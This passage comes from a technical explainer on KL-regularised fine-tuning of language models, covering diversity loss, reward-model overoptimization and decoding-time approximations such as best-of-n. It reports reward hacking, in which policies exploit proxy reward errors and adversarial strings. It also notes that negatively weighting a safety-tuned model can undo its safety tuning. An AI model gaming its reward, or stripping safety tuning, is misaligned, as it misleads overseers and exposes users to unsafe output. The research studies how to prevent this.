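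5. Use R^(1−κ) − 1 as the reward, with a maximum of 10, and update the policy.

If the policy produces a correct response a quarter as often as it should, R is 4. The reward is then 3 at κ = 0, 1 at κ = 0.5, and 0.001 at κ = 0.999. A failing response gets −1 in each case. At κ = 0.999, all correct responses get almost the same reward, so training is practically the same as maximising the pass rate.

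A formula that they prove for this divergence shows how the balance shifts. For a policy with pass rate μ, the divergence from the filtered model is

(1 − μ^κ)/(κ(1 − κ)) + μ^κ·D,

where D measures how far the proportions among the policy's correct responses are from the filtered model's. Suppose that two correct answers are equally common under the filtered model. At κ = 0.999, failing 1% of the time costs about 10, while dropping one of the answers completely costs only 0.69. At κ = 0.25, the costs are 0.013 and 2.2. The parameter thus sets how much accuracy training will sacrifice to keep correct answers in proportion.

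### Accuracy and coverage on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 theorems. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 other theorems. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems that the proofs use.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of lemmas used |
|---|---|---|---|
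| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| Direct training for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| κ = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| κ = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| κ = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| κ = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| κ = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| κ = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty solves many more theorems than the base model on the first attempt, but 11 fewer within 256 attempts. For one theorem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Lower values of κ preserve more variety but reduce accuracy.

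The record coverage of 88.5% exceeds that of direct training for pass@k by only two theorems. The setting κ = 0.96 is more interesting because it nearly matches GRPO's accuracy and solves ten more theorems than GRPO within 256 attempts. That lead is only one theorem at κ = 0.97 and five at κ = 0.98, so part of the gain at 0.96 may be luck.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the divergence used with a restricted policy class, not from the target. The comparison with their main GRPO run can't establish this, because that run had no KL penalty. It therefore did not minimise a reverse KL to any product, and nothing in its objective favoured the base model's proportions. A fairer comparison is with GRPO at β = 0.1, which has a varied target and gives results much closer to those of the low-κ runs. Compared with the κ = 0.25 run, it scores 1.3 points lower in pass@1 and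 proves three fewer theorems at pass@256, but its proofs use slightly more varied lemmas. In this experiment, a strong enough KL penalty restores most of the coverage.

That penalised run also ended far from its target. With an exponent of 10, the ideal product would raise a success rate of one in 256 to about 99%. It would therefore solve on the first attempt nearly every theorem that the base model can solve at all, giving a pass@1 of around 86% instead of 60.7%. The shortfall could come from training for only 200 steps, the limits of the network, or a failure to generalise to new theorems. These results show that a loss of coverage can be avoided by accepting somewhat lower accuracy, but not which of these limits causes the loss.

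### Raters who prefer typical text

Checking a proof involves no human taste, but training a chatbot usually does. If people favour familiar wording when two responses are equally good, the reward model learns this preference as well. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues put forward such a typicality bias in 2025 in their work on verbalized sampling, which asks a model to write out several answers with their probabilities. Suppose that the learned reward is

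r(y) = true quality(y) + c·log p(y),

where c measures the strength of the bias. As in the two-exponent policy, a multiple of log p in the reward raises the exponent on the base model, here from 1 to 1 + c/β, although training still uses the standard objective. Answer B in the four-answer example is twice as probable as C under the base model. At β = 0.1, a bias of c = 0.1 makes the exponent 2 and the ratio 4, and a bias of c = 0.5 makes the exponent 6 and the ratio 64.

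The bias also changes the result as the penalty approaches zero. It gives the more typical of two equally good answers a slightly higher reward, so all the probability goes to the most typical of the best answers. Typicality bias may therefore concentrate the target itself, in which case even perfect training would reproduce the loss of diversity.

If c multiplies the log probability of a whole response, it can't be very large for long responses. The two 100-token responses discussed earlier differ by 18.2 in log probability. With c = 0.1, the more typical one would lead by 1.8 points, and raters would choose it 86% of the time even if the two were equally good. A smaller c can still matter because the exponent depends on c/β. At β = 0.01, a c of 0.01 doubles the exponent.

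One could estimate c by checking whether the difference in log p predicts raters' choices between equally good responses. However, it is hard to establish that the responses are equally good without relying on the raters' own verdicts. Clear writing tends to be both probable and good, so a careless estimate would count some real quality as bias.

Diversity can be lost without typicality bias. The bigram policy collapsed under an exact check and GRPO lost coverage on Lean proofs, both without that bias (c = 0). Typicality bias could still add to the loss in chat models. GX-Chen and colleagues' method replaces the rewards of all good responses, which should remove any such bias among them, but it did not restore semantic diversity in their chat test. This suggests that other causes also operate there, though the evidence is weak because short runs may stop well before they reach the corrected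 target.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising κ gradually during training, so that the policy first learns to cover many correct answers and only later to avoid mistakes. If the resulting policy were more varied than one trained at the high κ from the start, the path of training would matter. If the two were equally varied, the loss of diversity would more likely come from the best policy in the class at that κ. The researchers had not yet run this test.

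Where an automatic check exists, one can test the explanations more directly, using exact samples from the filtered model:

1. Measure how varied these samples are. If they are no more varied than the fine-tuned model's correct responses, the concentration was already in the base model.
2. Train a copy of the base model to imitate them. If it can't become both accurate and varied on the training problems, the network is probably unable to represent the target, or at least to learn it from examples.
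3. If imitation succeeds, continue from this copy with the usual reward and KL penalty. If it stays varied, ordinary fine-tuning loses diversity on the way to the target. If it collapses, starting near the target isn't enough, and the cause lies in the objective or in its noisy gradient updates.

The second step needs a large, regularly refreshed supply of samples. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that training on a fixed pool of accepted responses can overfit to that pool, which could be mistaken for a limit of the network. The second step also works best on problems that the base model solves fairly often, because collecting correct responses to other problems takes many samples.

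A yes-or-no check can't reveal typicality bias. One could test for it by fine-tuning two copies of the model with the same human-trained reward model, subtracting the estimated bias c·log p from the reward for one copy, and comparing their variety at the same true quality. The correction should matter more at small β, because the bias enters the exponent as c/β. A loss of diversity that came only from the network or the path of training would not disappear with this correction.

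## Whether the base model protects against a wrong reward

Every reward model is wrong somewhere, and many engineers keep the KL penalty mainly to limit the harm from these errors. Testing whether it does requires tracking two quantities as the exponent λ grows: the proxy reward r, which training raises, and the true value V of the responses, which a gold reward measures.

### Independent errors

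Suppose that r = V + E, and that the true value V and the error E are independent and normally distributed over the base model's responses. Since exp(λr) = exp(λV)·exp(λE), the product tilts V and E separately. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean by λ times its variance, so

gain in true value = λ·Var(V),

gain in proxy reward = λ·(Var(V) + Var(E)),

KL(π‖p) = λ²·(Var(V) + Var(E))/2.

True value V never falls as λ grows. The error only reduces how much V rises for a given KL divergence from the base model. If V has a variance of 1 and the reward is exact, a KL divergence of 1 raises V by 1.41 points. If the error has three times the variance of V, the same divergence raises V by 0.71 points.

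Even without normality, if V and E are independent and the product exists, the factor exp(λE) has no effect on the distribution of V, and the factor exp(λV) can only raise its mean. Independence is the crucial assumption. If V and E are jointly normal but correlated, the gain becomes λ·(Var(V) + Cov(V, E)), which is negative at every positive λ if the error is large enough and tends to favour bad responses. Even then, mean true value moves in only one direction as λ increases. It can rise and then fall only if the relation between error and value changes as the scores get higher.

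### How true value can rise and then fall

For any errors, the same calculation that gave the growth of the mean reward shows that

dE[V]/dλ = Cov(V, r),

with the covariance taken under the current policy. True value rises while better-scored responses are also better on average, and falls once they aren't.

In the four-answer example, suppose that D is a flattering wrong answer. Its proxy reward is still 2, but its true value is 0, the same as A's, while B and C each have a true value of 1. The mean true value is then 0.45 under the base model, 0.58 at λ = 1, 0.51 at λ = 2 and 0.14 at λ = 4. It peaks at 0.59 when λ = 1.15. Raising λ mainly shifts probability from A to B and C before that point, and from B and C to D after it.

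The base model protects the policy here because it rarely writes the bad answer D. But making D a hundred times rarer only moves the peak from λ = 1.15 to about 3.5, because the protection grows with the logarithm of D's rarity, while the effect of D's inflated score grows in proportion to λ.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a worse case, in which the proxy reward r is heavy-tailed under the base model. This means that the probability of r exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. The average of exp(λr) under the base model is then infinite for every positive λ, so the product can't be normalized into a probability distribution, however large the KL coefficient.

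Their proof constructs policies that raise the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t, while keeping the relative probabilities among responses above t, and among those below it, unchanged. For example, suppose that for any t above 1, a fraction t^(−3) of the base model's responses have a proxy reward above t. Then one response in a billion scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that produces them once in a thousand times gains 1.5 points of mean reward with a KL of only 0.013. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the gain is 15 points and the KL is 0.0003. Mean true value hardly changes unless true value is heavy-tailed too, because almost all responses are the same as before.

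The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. To learn one, a network would first have to sample a response that the base model writes once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow during training than that the divergence shrinks to zero. But the problem can also arise without a KL penalty. They prove a similar result for keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the mean true value of the kept responses falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

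The same researchers tested whether a real reward model has heavy tails. They scored 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for adversarial strings. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the average but had a log probability of −1,340 under Llama. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could always give a response from the top 1/600,000 of ordinary responses.

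Here the base model gives the protection people hope for. An average response with a log probability of −130 would stay more likely than the adversarial string until λ reached about 470. But the evidence covers only two fairly small reward models and one search method. It also concerns the tail of the whole reward, so we can only infer the tail of the error.

Light tails aren't sufficient if the error depends on the true value. In one of the paper's examples, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. At every level of true value the error averages zero. High scores nevertheless come mostly from mediocre responses with lucky errors, so the mean true value approaches 1 as λ grows, instead of increasing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the normal tail favours the upper end of the interval.)

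### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised GPT-3-style policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

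They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Under both, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of KL(π‖p), two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d),

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d),

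where a and b are fitted constants. Close to the starting model, the best-of-n curve follows the square-root law derived earlier. Its peak is at d = a/(2b). They chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

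Independent normal errors can't explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues show that under such errors, when a response's proxy reward rises, its expected true value rises by a fixed fraction of that amount, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), where V is the true value and E is the error. The gold reward would then keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, but Kwa and colleagues consider dependence between error and value more likely, since the reward models they examined had light tails.

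Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given divergence from the starting model, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, as expected if the penalty steers training towards the product. But their gold reward was no higher, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how fast the policy moves, even without the penalty.

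KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, yet its gold reward peaked higher. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither reward.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. Smaller models and models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in win rates.

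### How much optimisation the data can support

The experiments of 2022 left open how far one should optimise a proxy trained on a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper bound for responses whose true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, any policy's gain in true value is at most

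σ·√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term is the square-root law again. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the others. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test the bound, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found each proxy's peak gold reward over the whole range of optimisation, using both best-of-n and the product itself, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 stored responses to each prompt by exp(λr). For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The product gave almost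 the same figures. A line in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, so for this proxy the data support slow, logarithmic growth but do not determine its exact form.

Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4. Since KL is roughly proportional to λ², the extra data justifies an exponent λ only about 1.4 times as large.

The theorem explains why the true value levels off, but not why it then falls. In the construction that attains the bound, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true value given all the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder can't reduce the average true value, because a response with little evidence about it gets a score near the average rather than an inflated one. Over-optimisation therefore depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses, as well as on how much data it has. In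 a network trained on comparisons, nothing reliably pulls those scores towards the average.

### Choosing the exponent near the peak

If gold reward rises and then falls, one can look for the top. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They studied best-of-n and soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to exp(λr). Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses λ or n as follows:

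1. Collect responses from the base model and score each with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile, which makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Compute how the mean true reward changes with the parameter.
4. Find the value at which the change is zero, by bisection or a similar method.

For soft best-of-n, the condition in step 4 is Cov(V, r) = 0, the same as for the product. The resulting λ applies to percentiles because of step 2, so it can't be used as the exponent on raw scores.

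Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. If the four-answer example gains a fifth answer with a base probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of 2, mean true value peaks near λ = 1.15, falls to about 0.04 near λ = 6, and then climbs towards 2. For the product, mean true value is guaranteed to have a single peak if true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. If that is not known, computing the whole curve is safer than searching for one root.

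One controlled test used a proxy that was exact except for the top few per cent of 60,000 responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. With 5% of responses affected, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Other tests used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimisation occurred, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak gold reward without the later fall. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, and the best exponent was zero, which means using the base model unchanged. Wang and colleagues extend the same idea to fitted and negative weights on both factors.

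HedgeTune needs true scores for a set of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge, so λ is only as reliable as that model's scores.

### Coverage and a more cautious penalty

A reward model can have a low average error and still make the errors that matter most. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model overrates one response in 400 by a full point but scores the rest exactly. Its root-mean-square error ε over the base model's responses is only 0.05. But a batch of 1,000 responses has a 92% chance of containing at least one overrated response, and best-of-n is likely to choose it.

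Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect such errors to the base model through a quantity called coverage. For a policy π it is

C(π) = E[π(y)/p(y)],

averaged over responses from π. It is 1 if π is the base model. For the filtered model it is one over the base pass rate, so it is 100 if the base model passes 1% of the time. The mean error under any policy is at most √C(π)·ε, which limits the damage from every possible pattern of errors. There is also a limit on what any method can achieve. Given a good policy with coverage C, the worst case for any algorithm is to fall short of that policy by at least √C·ε/4. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.125 points.

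A small KL doesn't imply small coverage. The policy that raised one-in-a-billion responses to one in a thousand has a KL of only 0.013, but its coverage is about 1,000. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2. The ideal policy becomes

π(y) = p(y)·max{0, (r(y) − ν)/β},

where the constant ν makes the probabilities sum to one and β is now the weight of the χ² penalty. The base model is still a factor, but the preference term grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this policy can multiply a response's base probability by at most 11. The ordinary product can multiply it by up to 22,000.

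Their algorithm approximates this policy by drawing responses from the base model, estimating ν from them, and accepting each one with probability proportional to the new factor. With β well chosen, its worst-case loss matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. Best-of-n is worse in general. Even with the best n, its loss can be of order ε^(2/3) rather than ε, which is 0.046 rather than 0.01 when ε = 0.01. Drawing more responses also weakens the guarantee for best-of-n, but not for the cautious method. According to an earlier paper that Huang and colleagues cite, the KL-regularised product can miss the optimal guarantee whatever the KL coefficient.

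The table compares the two methods on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. It gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to that model. Standard errors are about one point.

| Reward model | Cautious method | Best of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 | +4.1 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 | +12.1 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |

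The cautious χ² policy prevents the damage from the weakest reward model, but it does no better than best-of-n with the two strongest reward models. The comparison also favours the χ² policy, because the researchers used its best β but didn't tune n for best-of-n. They didn't include the KL-regularised product, so these results don't show that the χ² policy beats a product with a well-chosen λ.

### Changing the shape of the reward

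Another way to restrain high scores is to transform the reward before exponentiating it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that Bradley–Terry rewards treat every improvement alike, although improvements matter less once a response is already good. Its transformed reward is

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r₀),

where σ is the logistic function and r₀ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Subtracting r₀ is necessary because the transformation isn't linear, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry rewards would otherwise affect the policy. Far below the reference, u rises almost point for point with r. Far above it, u flattens out at zero.

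Exponentiating u gives σ(r − r₀), the probability of beating the reference response. The policy is therefore proportional to p·σ(r − r₀)^λ, which is the base model conditioned on winning λ independent comparisons against the reference response. Because σ(r − r₀)^λ never exceeds one, the policy can be normalized at every positive λ, even if the original reward has a heavy tail.

The four-answer example, with r₀ = 1, shows what the χ² penalty and the transformation gain and lose. The last two columns give the mean true value, first if D is worthless and then if it is worth 2 points.

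| Policy | A | D | D worth 0 | D worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, λ = 4 | 0% | 86% | 0.14 | 1.85 |
| Product, λ = 1.5 | 14% | 29% | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Transformed reward, λ = 4 | 6% | 32% | 0.62 | 1.26 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.25 | 0% | 28% | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Lowering the exponent to 1.5 limits D but brings back the useless answer A. The other two policies limit D about as much and still suppress A, so they do better than the smaller exponent whether or not D's score is right. All three cautious policies lose a lot if D is the best answer.

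A transformation that preserves the order of the responses only postpones over-optimisation. D still has the highest score, so the policy still concentrates on it as λ grows, and best-of-n makes the same choices as before. Flattening the reward can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, it penalises a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

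### When a smaller exponent helps

Lowering λ helps if the policy is past a peak, that is, if Cov(V, r) is negative among the responses it currently generates. Trusted judges can score a sample of these responses to estimate the covariance. A sample from the base model is less informative, because responses that the proxy reward overrates may be too rare to appear in it. If the covariance is positive, lowering λ only reduces value, even when the proxy reward greatly exaggerates the gain from a higher λ.

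No positive exponent λ helps if the proxy reward is higher for worse responses throughout the range, as it was in some of Khalaf and colleagues' runs. With a heavy-tailed reward, no positive λ defines a policy unless the scores are bounded or transformed.

Errors that changing the exponent can't fix are probably more common. Right and wrong answers that pass the same check stay in the same ratio as in the base model at every λ. If 10% of the base model's answers to a problem are right and another 5% are wrong but pass, changing the exponent can raise accuracy from 10% towards 67%, but no further. Going higher requires a better check or a better base model.

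## Whether the product can be sampled without retraining

In the four-answer example, we can sample the product by computing each weight p·exp(λr), adding the weights to get Z, and dividing each weight by Z to get the probabilities. With text, the weight of any one response is still easy to compute, but Z is a sum over more strings than any computer can list. Fine-tuning avoids the sum by training a network to approximate the product. Other methods leave the base model unchanged and do more computation for each answer.

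If the reward has a known maximum r_max, the accept-or-reject procedure from the Bayesian reading samples the product exactly without computing Z. It accepts each draw with probability exp(λ·(r − r_max)), so each accepted answer takes exp(λ·r_max)/Z draws on average, which is 17 at λ = 4 in the four-answer example. For a yes-or-no check, the average is μ/A, where A is the base model's pass rate and μ is the product's. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% takes 9 draws per answer, but raising it from one in a million to 90% takes 900,000. A trained reward model usually has no known maximum, and if the guess for it is set high to be safe, nearly every draw is rejected.

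### Tokens and whole responses

Multiplying the two factors separately at every token generally gives a different distribution from multiplying them over whole responses. Suppose the first token is a or b, each with probability 0.5, and the ending passes a check with probability 0.01 after a and 0.5 after b. Filtering whole responses leaves a weight of 0.005 on those that start with a and 0.25 on those that start with b, or 2% and 98% after normalizing. Filtering token by token keeps a and b at 50% each, because both can still lead to a valid response, and removes only the invalid endings.

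The missing quantity is the expected future weight of each prefix s,

W(s) = E[exp(λ·r(y))],

averaged over the ways in which the base model would complete s. The product's next-token probabilities are

p(token | s) · W(s + token) / W(s).

The earlier formula for the filtered model, which uses the chances of passing before and after each token, is the limit of this one for large λ. W(s) is also the average of W(s + token) over the base model's next tokens, so one could in principle work backwards from complete responses. But W of the empty prefix is Z, so computing W exactly is at least as hard as computing the original sum. Estimating W from sampled completions also takes a lot of computation, because prefix a needs about a hundred completions to produce one success, and there may be 50,000 candidate tokens at every step.

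For a yes-or-no check,

W(s) = 1 + (e^λ − 1)·P(pass | s).

At λ = 2.2, W is 1.08 after *a* and 5.01 after *b*, so the product starts with *a* 18% of the time. With pass/fail rewards, W can be computed for any exponent from the probability of success, so one predictor of success for unfinished responses would work for every exponent. With graded rewards, each exponent has its own W.

### Changing the exponent of a tuned model

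A fine-tuned model already contains an estimate of this future weight, because its next-token probabilities reflect how well each continuation tends to turn out. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) uses one such model to approximate the products at all other exponents.

Let π₁ be the ideal policy for KL coefficient β. Since π₁ is proportional to p·exp(r/β), the factor exp(r/β) is proportional to π₁/p. Multiplying the exponent by m therefore gives

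p·exp(m·r/β) ∝ p·(π₁/p)^m = p^(1−m)·π₁^m.

The ideal policies for all KL coefficients are thus geometric mixtures of the base model and a single tuned model. In the four-answer example, squaring the λ = 1 row, dividing by the base probabilities and rescaling gives the λ = 2 row. For m between 0 and 1, the formula is the classical logarithmic opinion pool, with weights that sum to one. Values of m above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned model.

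The mixture of whole responses still requires a sum over all strings, so Liu and colleagues mix the models at each token. Each model computes an unnormalised log probability, or logit, for every possible next token. Liu and colleagues add m times the tuned model's logits to (1 − m) times the base model's, convert the result into probabilities, and sample the next token.

The two-token example illustrates the error. Suppose the tuned model is exactly the product at λ = 2.2. The table gives the share of responses that start with the token a.

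| m | λ | Exact product | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 33.8% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 8.8 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The token-level mixture is accurate near m = 1 and far off at m = 4. The exact product averages exp(m·r/β) over the endings, while the mixture averages exp(r/β) and then raises the average to the power m. For m above 1, the mixture's value is smaller, and the shortfall is largest for openings that rarely succeed. A large m therefore steers the model away from openings with a small chance of a very good result.

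Liu and colleagues compared their mixed models with models retrained at each KL coefficient. They tuned T5-Large for summarisation at β = 0.1 and used multipliers from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to exponents from 5 to 100. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 texts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for multipliers above 1, and the win rates of both suggested that β = 0.1 was too strict. A second measure was how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log probability. On this measure, the gap between mixed and retrained models grew with the multiplier.

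For the chat model Zephyr-7B, also tuned at β = 0.1, scores on a set of chat questions peaked near m = 1 and were almost as high at m = 0.5. At m = 10, the mixture started to produce incoherent text. The researchers then retrained the model at β = 0.2, which corresponds to m = 0.5. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on chat, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its ability in mathematics.

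Running two models doubles the time and memory for each answer. Liu and colleagues therefore also suggest using the mixture only to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. The derivation assumes that the tuned model has reached its target, which is doubtful for the reasons given in earlier sections. If training has made some good answers rare, extrapolating with m above 1 makes them rarer still.

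### Combining several tuned models

The same algebra can combine models tuned for different rewards. Suppose that models π₁, π₂, … start from the same base model, with the same β and rewards r₁, r₂, …. If the weights w₁, w₂, … sum to one, then

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … ∝ p·exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)/β).

The base model has a total exponent of one in the product, so the product is the ideal policy for the weighted reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply the product token by token. They always take the token with the largest weighted product, so their method searches for a likely response instead of sampling from the distribution. Because the method yields no sampling policy, they could not measure its KL divergence from the base model.

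In one test, multi-objective decoding combined three Llama-2-7B models tuned separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, it earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the three models' parameters. Retraining for the weighted reward did better when balancing harmlessness against humour, but it needs a new training run for every set of weights. Multi-objective decoding needs one tuned model per objective, all with the same tokenizer, and must run all of them for each answer.

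The combination weights can also be negative. With weights such as 2 and −1, the combined model moves against one of its objectives and still writes meaningful text, whereas averaging the models' parameters fails. Shi and colleagues point out that getting unsafe behaviour therefore doesn't require training an unsafe model. Anyone who has the parameters of a safety-tuned model and a second model can subtract the safety tuning.

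### Best-of-n as an approximate product

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, needs no tuned model at all. Papers often state that its KL divergence from the base model equals

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.20 for n = 8 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, for instance, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. They also bound the gap for rewards without ties. It is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the largest probability of any single response, so the formula is accurate when the n draws are very unlikely to include the same response twice. That is usually true of long texts, but then a yes-or-no check produces ties.

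Best-of-n is exactly a product policy under such a check. The first passing draw has the same distribution as a sample from the filtered model, and if every draw fails, the result is an ordinary failing response. Relative probabilities within the passing and failing groups therefore match the base model's, and the pass rate is 1 − (1 − A)^n, where A is the base model's pass rate. The corresponding exponent varies by prompt and is larger when the base model already passes more often. With n = 22, it is 3.2 if the base model passes 1% of the time, 4.4 if it passes 10% of the time, and 15.2 if it passes half the time.

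With graded rewards, best-of-n depends only on how the responses rank. Let F be the fraction of base-model responses that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies that response's base probability by about n·F^(n−1). Near the top of the ranking this is close to an exponential in F, so best-of-n resembles a product whose reward is the percentile and whose exponent is n − 1. Drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution turns the power of F into an exponential, which according to Wang and colleagues gives a closer match when rewards are uniform.

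For raw scores, Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, work out a rough equivalent. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-n has about the same typical reward as a product with

λ ≈ [√(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n))]/σ.

For σ = 1, the effective exponent is 2.4 at n = 100, 3.1 at n = 1,000 and 4.8 at n = 1,000,000, so large increases in n raise it only modestly. Best-of-n also matches the product only partly, because its rewards vary less as n grows, whereas the product's rewards keep the variance they had under the base model.

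Best-of-n sampling and the product nevertheless require similar KL divergence from the pretrained model to reach a given mean reward. If rewards are standard normal, the best of 1,000 samples has a mean reward of 3.24, with a KL divergence of 5.91. The product reaches the same mean reward with a KL divergence of 5.25, the minimum for any policy.

### Choosing at random among the draws

Best-of-n offers no control over the exponent apart from n. Soft best-of-n, described earlier, selects one of the n draws with probability proportional to exp(λr), and it approaches the product as n grows. Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that

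KL(product‖soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + Var(w)/(n·E[w]²)), with w = exp(λr),

where the mean and variance are over the base model's responses. The bound shrinks like 1/n, and they show that no faster rate holds in general.

The number of draws needed depends on the same coverage C that limits the damage from reward errors, since Var(w)/E[w]² equals C − 1 for the product. Keeping the bound below 0.1 takes about 10(C − 1) draws. For a yes-or-no check with a base pass rate of 10% and λ = 4.4, C − 1 is 7.1, so 68 draws are enough. If the base pass rate is one in a million and λ is large, the number rises to about ten million draws.

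Without knowing C, one can use a cruder bound for rewards between 0 and 1, which Verdun and colleagues also derive. An error of at most ε is guaranteed whenever

λ ≤ log(1 + 4nε).

With 1,000 draws and ε = 0.1, exponents up to 6 are safe, and a million draws raise the limit only to 12.9. A value such as β = 0.001 gives an exponent of 1,000, which is far outside this range. Even so, a yes-or-no check with a fairly high pass rate needs only a moderate number of draws.

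Wang and colleagues extend the 1/n rate to their two-exponent policy, but sampling from it can take an enormous number of draws. At α = 2, if the two 100-token responses discussed earlier have equal rewards, one gets about 80 million times the selection weight of the other.

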